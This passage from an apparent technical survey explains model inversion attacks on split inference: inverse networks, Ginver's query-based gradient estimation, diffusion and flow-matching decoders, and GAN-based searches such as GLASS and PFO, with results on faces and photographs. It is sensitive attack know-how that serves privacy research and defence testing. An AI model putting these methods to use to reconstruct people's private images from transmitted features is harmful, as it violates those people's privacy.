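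They trained this decoder on half of ImageNet and applied it to a CLIP vision transformer. MS-SSIM was 0.99 for a cut at layer 0, 0.91 at layer 6 and 0.74 at layer 12. At layer 6, the decoder did better than their search with the deep image prior on MS-SSIM (0.91 against 0.86) but worse on LPIPS (0.18 against 0.08). An averaged image would be expected to score this way, since it has large structures in the right places but lacks texture.

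### Why the attacker needs no gradients from the client part

Training adjusts only the weights of g. The stored representations are fixed, so backpropagation stops at them and never passes through the client part. The attacker only needs to give the client part inputs and record its outputs. The inverse networks in He et al. had an entirely different architecture from the target's.

The inverse network can therefore invert procedures that have no useful gradient. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this on local binary patterns, a hand-designed description of texture. The procedure compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, records whether each neighbour is brighter, and counts how often each pattern of results occurs in every block of 16 by 16 pixels. Brightening a pixel slightly usually changes none of the comparisons, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a search.

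Dosovitskiy and Brox measured error as the distance between the reconstruction and the original, divided by the average distance between two test images. Their network's error was 0.38 for local binary patterns and 0.24 for HOG, which describes an image by the directions of its edges. Two earlier methods, including Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, had errors of 0.61 and 0.63 for HOG. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that their network's advantage is unsurprising, because it is trained to minimise this error.

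The same reasoning applies to a device that compresses its representations before sending them. Perera and colleagues trained their decoder on JPEG-compressed representations and did not need to model the compression. The decoder assumes that the representation keeps the image's layout, so it would not work on arbitrary lists of numbers. An attacker does not need the client part's weights or architecture, but a decoder designed for the wrong layout will work poorly.

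### The autoencoder control

A reconstruction from a deep layer may be blurred because AlexNet discarded the detail or because the inverse network is too weak to reconstruct it. To tell which, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders, in which an encoder and a decoder learn together to reproduce the input. The encoder had AlexNet's architecture and started from its weights, and the decoder had the same design as the inverse network. The only difference from training the inverse network alone was that the encoder's weights could also change.

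At the higher layers, the autoencoders had much lower errors than the inverse networks for the unmodified AlexNet. From the last convolutional layer, the autoencoders reconstructed images almost perfectly, while the inverse networks lost fine detail. The 9,216 numbers at that layer can therefore hold enough information for the decoder to reconstruct the image. Most of the loss there must come from AlexNet's training, which rewarded correct labels but not the preservation of other information. From the fully connected layers, even the autoencoders' images were blurred, though far less than the inverse networks', so the small size of those layers accounts for part of the loss.

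The autoencoders had a surprisingly high error at the first layer, and the best images came from the fourth. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute the first-layer error to that layer's filters, which move in steps of four pixels, and to the max-pooling after them. Removing the four-pixel steps greatly reduced the error. They suggest that the deeper autoencoders did better because their longer decoders could learn a stronger prior. This is consistent with the rule that pre-images grow with depth, because the rule applies to the layers of a single network and each autoencoder has its own weights.

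The control probably overstates how much AlexNet discarded. An encoder and decoder trained together can learn a code that is easy to decode. AlexNet's activations may contain some of the missing detail in a form that this decoder can't extract.

*Position Matters* gives evidence that the training objective affects how well inputs can be reconstructed. It compares two vision transformers with the same architecture, one trained to classify images and the other trained as a masked autoencoder. Reconstructions from the classifier were worse at deeper layers, but those from the masked autoencoder were almost as good at every depth.

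Dosovitskiy and Brox also changed representations before inverting them, to see which numbers affected the reconstructed image. At the first fully connected layer, setting all the non-zero numbers to the same value hardly changed the image, so the inverse network was relying almost entirely on which numbers were zero. At the last layer, the image depended little on the five highest class scores and much more on the small scores of the other 995 classes. The inverse network could recover an apple's colour from those scores, even when they had edited the photograph to make the apple blue.

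### Ginver: training without the originals

In *Ginver*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who has no public images similar to the private ones. They argued that assuming otherwise is unrealistic in fields such as medical imaging and facial recognition, where the attacker has to steal the data because they are sensitive and protected. Their attacker has representations that devices have already sent to the server, but not the inputs that produced them.

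Without the originals, the attacker can't compute a pixel error. Yin and colleagues replaced it with the representation distance, so their training minimises

‖f(g(h)) − h‖² + λ · TV(g(h))

where TV is total variation with β = 2. The inverse network produces an image, the client part turns that image into a representation, and training adjusts g to bring it closer to the one the device sent. They set λ close to zero for shallow cuts and raised it to as much as 3 for deep ones. This is the objective of the search in the previous section, except that training adjusts one network for all targets instead of adjusting each image separately.

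This removes the inverse network's main source of prior knowledge. In the two-number example, every output that sums to 3 has zero representation distance. If the two numbers are treated as neighbouring pixels, total variation among these outputs is lowest at (1.5, 1.5), whatever the private inputs are like. Training on public pairs with x₂ = 2x₁ would have led to (1, 2).

The new objective also brings back the need for gradients through the client part. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate them. For black-box access, Yin and colleagues estimated them by adding small random changes to the reconstructed image, running each changed version through the client part, and averaging the changes, weighted by the resulting distance:

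gradient ≈ (1/nσ) · Σ δᵢ · ‖f(x̂ + σδᵢ) − h‖²

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, δᵢ is a random change of size σ = 0.001, and n = 50 is the number of changes. Each image therefore needs 50 queries at every training step, whereas collecting ordinary pairs takes one query per public image. The attacker needs less public data but has to query the client part far more often.

The tests used CIFAR-10 images and 64-by-64-pixel greyscale versions of celebrity photographs from FaceScrub. With white-box access, structural similarity (SSIM) was above 0.9 for cuts after the first two activation layers. At the last convolutional layer, the median SSIM was 0.70 for CIFAR-10 and 0.65 for the faces. The mean squared error on the faces at that layer was about 0.01, compared with 0.04 for He and colleagues' search. With black-box access, SSIM stayed above 0.8 up to the fourth activation layer, but the images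 recovered from the last layer were unclear. The trained network recovered 100 images in about a second.

These results have two weaknesses as evidence about training without public data. The representations used for training came from the same dataset as the test images, so the attacker still learned from similar data, though in encoded form. Yin and colleagues also compared their method only with the search, not with an inverse network trained on pairs, so the results don't show how much worse the reconstructions are when the attacker lacks the originals.

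### How many public pairs the attacker needs

A network trained on few pairs may memorise them and give poor answers for new representations, which makes the ‖m − g‖² part of the squared error large. More pairs shrink this part by bringing g closer to the expected pre-image m, but they don't change the other part, which measures how much the possible inputs differ.

The number of training pairs varies widely across published experiments. Lei and colleagues used half of ImageNet's training set, or about 640,000 images, and *Position Matters* used a quarter. Perera and colleagues used 68,410. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, used at most 4,096 and measured the effect of using fewer. Their target was the last block of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and they scored 1,000 test images. The table shows PSNR, the share of reconstructions that a classifier labelled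 correctly, and the share in which a vision-language model found the same main object as in the original.

| Pairs | PSNR | Correct label | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20.31 dB | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| 1,024 | 20.04 dB | 27.7% | 14.5% |
| 256 | 19.45 dB | 31.1% | 12.8% |
| 128 | 19.01 dB | 27.7% | 12.5% |

Cutting the number of pairs by a factor of 32 made the reconstructions only 1.3 dB worse. The share of correct labels fell by a quarter, though not steadily. With 1,000 test images, differences of three points between rows could be chance.

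An attacker who trains a plain inverse network from random weights will probably need more than 128 pairs. Ren and colleagues built their attack around Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator already trained on a huge collection of pictures, so they needed the pairs mainly to train a mapping from ResNet-50's representations to the generator's compressed code for images. Most of the attack's prior knowledge of images came from the generator's training data, which the count of pairs doesn't include.

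The number of public examples matters much more in a related problem, recovering training images from gradients. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) describes a network that learns to do this. On CIFAR-10, its mean squared error was 0.027 with 1,000 public examples, 0.021 with 2,000, 0.015 with 5,000 and 0.010 with 10,000. The tenfold increase in examples lowered the error by about 4.3 dB. Gradients carry different information from representations, so these figures do not transfer directly, but they suggest that a learned inverse can still be far from its best after training on a few thousand examples.

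Adding more pairs also doesn't help if the public data is the wrong kind. In the two-number example, a network trained on a million pairs with x₁ = x₂ would still map 3 to (1.5, 1.5). For real images, *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) reports that when the cut was deep, reconstructions of private handwritten digits were much worse if the inverse network had been trained on other kinds of handwriting.

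## Closeness to the original and realistic detail

Matching the representation and staying close to the original are different aims, and a small example shows the trade-off between them. If the input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the client part squares it, the representation h is always 1.

The inverse network returns 0, the average of the two possible inputs, −1 and 1. Its squared error is always 1, and no method can achieve a lower expected squared error. But 0 is not a possible input, and the client part maps it to 0 instead of 1.

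The search minimises (x² − 1)², whose gradient is 4x(x² − 1). With small steps, it ends at +1 from a positive start and at −1 from a negative one, and both answers match h exactly. Half the time the answer is the true input and the squared error is 0. Otherwise it is off by 2 and the squared error is 4, so the average squared error is 2. A search started from the inverse network's answer, 0, would stay there because the gradient is zero.

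### Why a realistic answer costs twice the error

The factor of two is general. The expected squared error splits around the expected pre-image m as it did for an inverse network, even if the attacker picks the reconstruction x̂ at random, because x̂ and x vary independently once h is fixed:

E[ ‖x − x̂‖² ] = E[ ‖x − m‖² ] + E[ ‖x̂ − m‖² ]

The first term is the smallest possible error, which an ideal inverse network would achieve. If the attacker instead draws x̂ at random from the inputs consistent with h, according to their probabilities given h, x̂ varies around m exactly as x does. The second term then equals the first, so the total error is twice the minimum, which lowers PSNR by about 3 dB.

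A real search only loosely resembles such a draw. One that always starts at 0.5 always returns +1. A search with a prior looks for the most probable input, so its answers are also skewed. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, show this with an input that is −1, 0 or +1 and is observed with random noise. If −1 and +1 are each more than about 1.65 times as likely as 0, the most probable answer is never 0. They found the same effect in a set of noisy pictures, most of them handwritten digits and some of them blank squares. As the noise grew, the most probable answer was increasingly often a blank square, while the average answer was a blur.

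Blau and Michaeli distinguish two properties of a reconstruction method. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between reconstruction and original. Perceptual quality is how hard it is to tell the method's outputs from real images without seeing the originals. They measure it by the success rate of the best possible observer:

success = ½ + ½ · d(real images, reconstructions)

Here d is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It is unrelated to the total variation penalty on neighbouring pixels. In the plus-or-minus-one example, the observer always spots the inverse network's zeros. If the search starts at random points on either side of 0, its answers look exactly like real inputs, so the observer can only guess.

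They proved that when h does not determine the input, minimising a distortion measure does not reliably produce realistic outputs, whichever measure is used. Near the limit of what is possible, a method can improve its distortion or its realism only by making the other worse. This perception-distortion trade-off applies to SSIM and to distances between deep representations as well as to pixel error. LPIPS is also a distortion measure, since it compares the output with the original, and *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) lists it as one alongside squared error. Realism alone is of little use to an attacker, who could achieve it perfectly by returning random photographs unrelated to h.

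Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the exact shape of the trade-off for squared error:

D(P) = D* + [max(P* − P, 0)]²

P is the distance between the distribution of reconstructions and that of real images, measured as the smallest root-mean-square change that would turn one into the other. P* is this distance for the averages, D* is their squared error, and D(P) is the lowest squared error possible at distance P. In the plus-or-minus-one example, D* and P* are both 1, so the lowest error with perfect realism is 2. Moving the search's answers halfway towards 0 gives +0.5 or −0.5, at a distance of 0.5 from the real inputs. The formula gives an error of 1 + (1 − 0.5)² = 1.25. The squared error is 0.25 half the time and 2.25 the other half, which also averages 1.25.

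The added error grows with the square of P* − P, so the first small gain in realism adds almost no error. Freirich and colleagues also proved that an attacker who has both the average reconstruction and the best fully realistic one can reach every point between them by blending the two.

Full realism does not always double the error. Freirich and colleagues show that the doubling is unavoidable when h determines some components of the input exactly and gives no information about the others, but that a fully realistic estimator with less error usually exists when h gives partial information. The outputs of such an estimator cannot all reproduce their own h exactly. If they did, while as a whole following the distribution of real inputs, they would be random draws from the inputs consistent with h, and the error would be twice the minimum.

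### What each founding method minimises

Mahendran and Vedaldi's method searches for an image x̂ whose representation f(x̂) is close to the given representation h, while Dosovitskiy and Brox train an inverse network g so that its output g(f(x)) is close to the original image x. The search gives the lower error in the representation, and the inverse network gives the lower error in the image.

Both papers report tests of an older method, HOGgle, on HOG, the hand-designed description of edge directions, so the methods can be compared directly. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the error in the representation, which was 28 per cent for their search and 66 per cent for HOGgle. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the error in the image, which was 0.63 for the search, 0.61 for HOGgle and 0.24 for their own inverse network. The search is therefore far better than HOGgle at matching the representation but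 slightly worse at matching the image.

The same reversal appears on AlexNet. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) compares the two methods. The errors below are normalised as before, so an error of 100 per cent is as bad as returning some other photograph.

| AlexNet layer | Search, image error | Search, representation error | Inverse network, image error |
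|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 71% | 19% | 35% |
| fc6 | 80% | 19% | 51% |
| fc7 | 82% | 16% | 56% |
| fc8 | 84% | 9% | 58% |

The paper gives no representation error for the original inverse networks, but it gives one for a larger network trained on the same pixel error. At fc6 that network had an image error of 46 per cent and a representation error of 79 per cent, compared with 80 and 19 per cent for the search.

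From the higher layers, the search gives sharper images but loses the original colours and positions, while the inverse network gives blurred images with the colours and rough positions right. AlexNet's deep layers must therefore keep some information about colour and position, even though the search doesn't recover it. The methods probably differ because only one colouring matches the representation among natural photographs, while the search also considers unnatural images with other colourings that match almost as well.

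Neither result shows that one method is better for every purpose. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of black and white stripes. A plain grey image is half as far from the original as the same stripes shifted by one stripe width, though the shifted stripes look far more like the original. This is the plus-or-minus-one example with black and white in place of the two signs.

### Training an inverse network to produce detail

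An inverse network can produce sharp images if its training loss measures more than pixel accuracy. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) added two terms to the pixel error. The first, a perceptual loss, compares the features that an already trained network computes for the reconstruction and the original, usually at AlexNet's conv5 layer, which tolerates small shifts but responds to edges and texture. The second, an adversarial loss, comes from another network trained to tell reconstructions from real photographs, while the inverse network is trained to produce images that this network classifies as real.

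The loss terms were removed in turn for reconstructions from fc6. With the pixel error alone, the images were blurred. Without the adversarial loss, they were very noisy, because many unnatural images have the same representation as the original. Without the perceptual loss, they were sharp but showed objects that were not in the original, because any natural-looking image that roughly fitted the blurred prediction satisfied the remaining terms. Leaving out the pixel error did the least damage, but it caused artefacts at the borders and made training less stable.

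With all three terms, the error at fc6 was 55 per cent in the image, a little worse than that of their earlier network, and 48 per cent in the representation, much lower than the pixel-trained network's 79 per cent. In another test they repeatedly ran a reconstruction through AlexNet and inverted the result. Several rounds changed the images little, whereas images from a pixel-trained network quickly drifted from the original.

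This network still returned one image for each representation. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered feeding it random noise as well, so that it could produce several. They pointed out that the public data contain only one image for each representation, so nothing in the training would make the network use the noise. Diffusion models avoid this problem because they are trained with noise as part of the input.

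### Diffusion models conditioned on the representation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model as the inverse network in *DIA*. During training, they added a random amount of noise to a public image and taught the model to predict that noise from the noisy image and the original image's representation. To reconstruct a private input, they started from pure noise and removed the predicted noise over 1,000 steps, guided throughout by the private input's representation. Supplying the representation only at the model's input caused visible artefacts. They suspected that its influence faded in later layers, so they added a companion network that feeds it in at every resolution.

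DIA was tested on small networks for CIFAR-10 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 40,000 public images for training. On a network with six convolutional layers, cut after the fourth, DIA reached a PSNR of 31.8 dB, against 23.4 and 24.3 dB for two plain inverse networks, one of them He and colleagues' design. When the cut came after the sixth layer, the advantage nearly vanished, with 19.8 dB against 19.5 and 19.6.

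The large gain after the fourth layer needs an explanation, because a generated sample should not beat an average on pixel error. The representation there has more than ten times as many numbers as the photograph, so an ideal average would probably be close to exact, and the plain networks evidently fell well short of it. On a vision transformer, He and colleagues' design scored between 21.3 and 21.4 dB after blocks 3, 6 and 9, which also looks like a limit of the decoder, while DIA reached 40.6 dB after block 3. But DIA's training was erratic. After block 6 it scored 27.8 dB when trained on CIFAR-10 and 38.6 dB when trained on a different dataset, and there is no obvious reason why less similar images should help so much.

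*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a pretrained image generator with frozen weights. It adds a ControlNet, a trainable copy of some of the generator's blocks that takes the representation as input and adds its output to that of the original blocks. The connecting layers start at zero, so training begins from the unmodified generator. The aim is to produce a natural image that the classifier represents in the same way as the original, not to recover the exact original.

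They inverted the representation just before the final pooling step in three image classifiers, using 10,000 photographs. The table shows the cosine similarity between the original image's representation and the generated image's, where 1 is a perfect match. It also shows how often the classifier's top prediction for the original was its top prediction, or among its top five, for the generated image.

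| Classifier | Cosine similarity | Same first choice | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 94% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 95% |

These similarities are modest for a method that aims to match the representation. FeatInv learns the link between images and representations from pairs and never checks the representation of a finished image. The layout of the grid also matters a great deal, since the top-five figure fell to between 42 and 47 per cent when Neukirch and colleagues first averaged the grid into a single vector.

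### FIA-Flow: an average and one correction

DIA and FeatInv start from noise that is unrelated to the representation. Ren and colleagues' method, FIA-Flow, starts from a prediction of the answer. It works on the compressed code of an autoencoder, whose decoder can turn the code back into a picture. An attack has three steps:

1. An alignment network turns the representation h into an estimated code, z₀. It first rearranges the representation's many channels into a finer grid, then combines information from several scales. It learns from public pairs by minimising the squared distance between z₀ and the true image's code z₁, plus the pixel error after decoding.
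2. A second network, adapted from Stable Diffusion 2.1, takes z₀ and predicts a correction v. The corrected code is z₀ + v.
3. The decoder turns the corrected code into an image.

The second network learns its correction by flow matching, a way of training a network to carry points from one distribution to another. For each public pair, Ren and colleagues draw a straight line from z₀ to z₁ and choose a random point on it:

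zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁, with t between 0 and 1

The network takes this point and t as input and learns to output the direction of the line, z₁ − z₀. Following the predicted directions in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1 normally takes many runs of the network, but FIA-Flow covers the whole distance in one step.

Flow matching alone would not produce sharp detail in one step. Many different true codes can correspond to the same z₀, and the network learns the average direction towards them, so a single step ends near their average. The sharpness in FIA-Flow must therefore come mainly from the LPIPS and pixel losses that Ren and colleagues also apply to the decoded image. FIA-Flow uses no noise, so each representation always gives the same picture.

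The table below compares FIA-Flow's alignment step with the full method to show what the correction adds. In each cell, the first number comes from decoding z₀ directly and the second from the full method. The last column is the share of reconstructions that a classifier labelled correctly.

| Target | PSNR | LPIPS | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first stage | 29.86 → 30.01 dB | 0.157 → 0.100 | 64.3% → 71.3% |
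| ResNet-50, last block | 20.36 → 20.31 dB | 0.643 → 0.397 | 4.4% → 36.8% |
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 20.46 → 20.64 dB | 0.620 → 0.405 | 5.7% → 28.8% |
| DINOv2, last block | 19.92 → 20.13 dB | 0.609 → 0.411 | 9.2% → 42.8% |

PSNR hardly changes, but LPIPS and the label test improve greatly when the network is cut at a deep layer. Taking more steps at ResNet-50's last block gives up more closeness to the original for more realistic detail. From one step to ten, PSNR falls from 20.3 to 19.2 dB, while the share of images in which a vision-language model found the same main object rises from 18 to 38 per cent.

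### Predicting the uncertainty as well as the average

An average says nothing about which details the representation leaves open. Perera and colleagues (November 2026) predict that too, and use it to choose where generation starts. Their method also works on an autoencoder's codes, and has five steps:

1. One network predicts the average code μ of the images that could have produced h.
2. Another network predicts how those codes spread around μ, as a matrix A.
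3. The attacker draws a list of random numbers ε from a standard normal distribution and computes the starting code z₀ = μ + Aε.
4. A flow-matching network moves z₀ to a realistic code, using h at every step.
5. The decoder turns the result into an image.

The first network is trained with squared error, so it predicts the average, as a plain inverse network would. The second learns to predict the spread of the first network's errors. For a single code value with error r and predicted spread σ, it minimises r²/(2σ²) + log σ. The first term penalises a spread that is too small for the errors, and the second penalises one that is too large. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average of r² over images with the same representation.

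A separate σ for each code value would miss how neighbouring values change together, as they do when an edge could lie in one of two places. If two neighbours are always both above or both below their averages, independent noise would push them in opposite directions half the time and start the generator from a combination that never occurs. The matrix A lets a value share the noise of up to 12 nearby positions in a 5 by 5 window. Predicting a full matrix for every pair of values would be impractical.

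The flow network is again Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained for the new task. Perera and colleagues add small layers that change each of its internal grids u into u + γu + β, where γ and β are grids computed from h. Both start at zero, so training begins from the original generator. The network also receives a map of the predicted spread. Conditioning on h is necessary because training without it only ensures that the outputs as a whole look like real images. A starting point computed from one photograph's representation could then end at an image that does not fit that representation.

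In the plus-or-minus-one example, μ is 0 and the spread is 1, so the starting point is a random number such as 0.3 or −1.2. At first, both answers are equally likely from any point, so the average direction is towards 0. Later, points to the right of 0 are more likely to be on a line to +1 and points to the left on a line to −1, so the average direction shifts towards the more likely answer. If the steps are small, positive starts end at +1 and negative starts at −1, so each answer comes up half the time. A single large step from any start would land on 0, which is the inverse network's answer.

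The real network behaves the same way. On ConvNeXt, going from one step to 20 runs of the network lowered PSNR from 21.87 to 20.78 dB but improved LPIPS from 0.42 to 0.17. The 1.1 dB drop is smaller than the 3 dB given by the doubling rule. This may be partly because the samples vary less than the true inputs do, but the comparison is rough because these networks average codes rather than pixels.

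### The comparison on five networks

Perera and colleagues inverted two image classifiers (ConvNeXt and Swin), an encoder trained without labels (DINOv3), and two encoders trained on captioned images (SigLIP 2 and PE). They retrained the rival methods on the same public images and tested on 4,474 other images at 512 by 512 pixels. The results below are averages over the five networks. FIA-Flow takes its usual single step. The alignment step alone, shown in its own row, is an inverse network that does not generate detail.

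| Method | PSNR | LPIPS | Same CLIP label | Segmentation score | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA-Flow, alignment only | 21.8 dB | 0.42 | 48% | 31% | 62% |
| FIA-Flow | 21.9 dB | 0.20 | 78% | 65% | 72% |
| FeatInv | 15.5 dB | 0.34 | 73% | 53% | 62% |
| Perera and colleagues | 20.9 dB | 0.17 | 80% | 67% | 74% |

The last three columns use models trained independently of the client part. They measure how often CLIP gives the reconstruction the same label as the original, how closely a segmentation model's object outlines match in the two images, and how often a vision-language model identifies the same main object in both.

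On every network, FIA-Flow or its alignment step has the highest PSNR, and Perera and colleagues' method has the lowest LPIPS. Its LPIPS is modestly lower than FIA-Flow's and much lower than the plain average's. FeatInv scores best on a measure of image quality that ignores the original, but its PSNR is more than 6 dB below the best. That is about twice the gap that a perfect random draw would produce, so much of its detail must be wrong in ways that better use of the information in the representation could have prevented.

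To test which parts of the method matter on ConvNeXt, Perera and colleagues kept the flow network conditioned on h and changed only the starting point. FID measures realism by comparing the statistics of a whole set of reconstructions with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better.

| Starting point | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Representation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise unrelated to h | 19.80 dB | 0.197 | 5.14 | 0.060 |
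| Predicted average, no noise | 21.24 dB | 0.262 | 11.74 | 0.085 |
| Average plus equal noise everywhere | 20.87 dB | 0.175 | 4.46 | 0.055 |
| Average plus separate noise for each value | 20.81 dB | 0.176 | 4.50 | 0.055 |
| Average plus noise shared between neighbours | 20.78 dB | 0.171 | 4.19 | 0.052 |

The average alone has the best PSNR and the worst result in every other column. Adding any reasonable amount of noise gives most of the improvement. Predicting a separate noise level for each value adds nothing, and sharing noise between neighbours adds a little. Removing h from the flow network worsens the results more, raising LPIPS from 0.171 to 0.212.

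### Whether the detail is recovered or invented

Sceptics are partly right that a sharp image may reveal no more than a blurred one, since the generator makes up whatever the representation lacks. The generator receives only h, so it cannot add information about the private photograph. To sustain the objection, however, sceptics must show that the visible content is wrong.

Detail that contradicts h increases the representation distance, so the distance can reveal this kind of error. The table shows the cosine distance for each target network, where 0 is a perfect match.

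| Target | FIA-Flow, alignment only | FIA-Flow | FeatInv | Perera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.122 | 0.054 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Swin | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.654 | 0.591 |
| DINOv3 | 0.148 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.424 | 0.282 | 0.350 | 0.282 |
| PE | 0.225 | 0.116 | 0.171 | 0.113 |

Adding detail always brings the representation closer to the observed one than that of the blurred average, often reducing the distance by half or more. The reason is the same as in the small example, where +1 and −1 match h and 0 does not. But wrong inputs from the pre-image would also match the observed representation. A larger distance also does not always mean a worse reconstruction. All four methods in the table have a distance above 0.56 on Swin and below 0.13 on ConvNeXt, yet for each of them CLIP gave the reconstruction the same label as the original more often on Swin.

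The tests with other models give stronger evidence, because these models have no connection to the client part and use only the picture itself. CLIP gave the reconstruction the same label as the original 80 per cent of the time, which would not happen if the generator usually invented the wrong object. Neukirch and colleagues found something similar with images generated from SwinV2's representations. ResNet-50's top label for the original was among its top five for the generated image 94 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues ran an object detector on everyday scenes and their reconstructions. The share of objects it found in both was 69 per cent for FIA-Flow and 56 per cent for its alignment step.

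Part of this gain comes from the generator putting the recovered information into a form that classifiers, detectors and people can use. The blurred average and the sharp image come from the same representation, but classifiers and detectors learn from sharp photographs and do badly on blurred ones. The sharp image is therefore more useful to an attacker, even though no new information has been recovered.

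None of these tests covers the details that identify a particular person or thing, such as the features of a face or the number on a house. A reconstruction can show the right kind of object in the right place and still get these details wrong. The best way to check them is to draw several images from the same representation. A detail that is the same in all of them probably comes from h, or from a strong regularity in the public data, and one that changes is a guess. Perera and colleagues' method allows this, and its map of predicted spread also marks the uncertain areas. FIA-Flow always returns the same image for a given representation, so its output doesn't show which details are guesses.

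### Inversion as a service

Perera and colleagues argue that inversion can be an attack or a service, depending on who uses it. They describe a camera that sends only representations to a server, which runs an object detector on them. Inversion reconstructs an image so that a person can check the detector's alerts. The server's operator can also run other vision models on the reconstructed image to perform new tasks, without changing anything on the camera.

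They accept a lower PSNR because of this purpose. They consider an image most useful when people and vision models can act on it as they would on the original, and LPIPS and the tests with other models measure this better than pixel error does. They also report that their method still leads when a defence has altered the representations.

Using reconstructed images is reasonable for tasks such as checking whether a person or a dog caused an alert, which depend on the kind of content the tests measured. The case is much weaker for identifying the person, since the generator would supply a plausible face whether or not the representation determined one. Letting a camera's operator view reconstructed images also removes a reason people give for split inference. The owner still saves computation on the device but can no longer say that the pictures stay there. Perera and colleagues acknowledge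 that others could use their method as an attack, and they encourage designers of defences to test against it.

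## Searching within a generative model and combining the two methods

FIA-Flow and the diffusion models described above turn a representation into an image, but they don't run the finished image through the client part to check that it produces the same representation. An attacker who has the client part's weights can add this check by searching within the generator.

Suppose someone has already trained a generator G on public images. It turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image G(z). The search keeps the usual objective but changes the code instead of the pixels:

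z* = argmin over z of [ ℓ(f(G(z)), h) + λ · R(z) ], and then x* = G(z*)

The gradient passes back through the client part and then through the generator to z, while the weights of both stay fixed. The deep image prior instead keeps z fixed and changes the weights of an untrained generator.

### How a generator limits the search

In the two-number example, the client part adds the numbers and the attacker sees 3. A generator trained on public examples with x₂ = 2x₁ would learn to output G(z) = (z, 2z). The search over z then minimises (3z − 3)². From z = 0 with a step size of 0.05, it moves to 0.9, then 0.99, and converges to 1, which gives the true input (1, 2). Without the generator, the search over the two numbers ended at (1.5, 1.5).

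The result depends on the public examples, as it does for an inverse network. If the examples all had x₁ = x₂, this search would also end at (1.5, 1.5).

A generator also rules out some correct answers. If the true input is (1, 2.5), the attacker sees 3.5, and the best match of the form (z, 2z) is about (1.17, 2.33). More search steps cannot improve on this match. A total variation penalty only discourages unlikely images, so strong evidence in h can override it, but no evidence in h can make a generator produce an image outside its range.

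Searching within a generative model comes from image editing. *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold* (2016) used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, to keep edited photographs looking natural. A GAN is a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. Researchers then developed many ways to find the latent code that reproduces a given photograph, a task called GAN inversion. Attacking split inference is the same task, except that the attacker doesn't have the photograph and so compares representations instead.

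### GLASS

*GAN You See Me?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GLASS, an attack that uses this search against split inference. Its generator is StyleGAN, in which an eight-layer mapping network turns a random code z into a second code, w. An image-building network then uses a copy of w at each of its layers. For images of 64 by 64 pixels there are ten copies, and the early ones affect the overall picture while the later ones affect fine detail.

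GLASS searches two spaces in turn:

1. In the Z space, it changes z to minimise the squared representation distance, plus total variation and a penalty that keeps z close to the random codes StyleGAN was trained on.
2. It converts the result to w, makes ten copies, and lets each copy change separately. This larger space is called W+. The objective keeps the representation distance and total variation but drops the penalty on z.

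The penalty in the first step is

R(z) = −½ · Σ (1 + log σ² − μ² − σ²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the code's values. It is 0 for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each term rises to about 0.81 if the standard deviation doubles. Without the penalty, z tends to drift to values that StyleGAN never received in training, and the images become distorted.

Li and colleagues order the searches this way because a small change to z alters many features of the image at once. They argue that these large changes help the search escape poor solutions early on. In W+, different copies control different features, so the search can then adjust one feature without disturbing the rest. This explanation is intuitive rather than proven.

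The GLASS experiments used a ResNet-18 that classifies faces from CelebA as attractive or not. The classifier was trained on 80,525 photographs of 3,000 people, and StyleGAN was trained on photographs of the other people in the collection. The attacks ran for 20,000 steps on 40 faces. When the network was cut after the third block of layers, GLASS had an LPIPS of 0.140, compared with 0.298 for the deep image prior. After the fifth block, GLASS still produced faces very similar to the originals, while the older searches recovered nothing useful.

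The deep image prior nevertheless had the best score after the fifth block on NIQE, a quality measure that does not use the original image. Its reconstructions were almost pure noise, and Li and colleagues attribute the score to NIQE being unstable on small images.

These conditions suit a generator unusually well because every image is a face in roughly the same position, and the public and private photographs come from one collection. Li and colleagues found it hard to search StyleGAN's codes with gradients on CINIC-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles. They switched to CMA, an optimiser that tries random variations of a code and moves towards the ones that score best.

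### Adjusting a generator block by block

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, extended the search to the numbers inside StyleGAN. They call the method progressive feature optimisation, or PFO. It begins much as GLASS does, by sampling many codes z, optimising them, and converting the result to w for a further search. It then divides the image-building network into blocks and works through them in order:

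1. Run the first block and treat its output as a grid of numbers that the search can change.
2. Run the remaining blocks to get an image, run the image through the client part, and compare the result with h.
3. Change the grid and the code w to reduce the distance, without letting either move too far from its starting value. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
4. Run the next block on the adjusted grid, and repeat the process on its output.

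Each stage gives the search more freedom, since a block's output can take values that no code would produce. The limit in the third step stops the search from using this freedom to make unrealistic images. This limit is an l1 ball, which means that the absolute values of the changes to all the numbers can add up to no more than a fixed radius. With a radius of 1, changes of 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1 are allowed because their absolute values add up to 0.9, but three changes of 0.6 add up to 1.8, so the search would have to shrink them.

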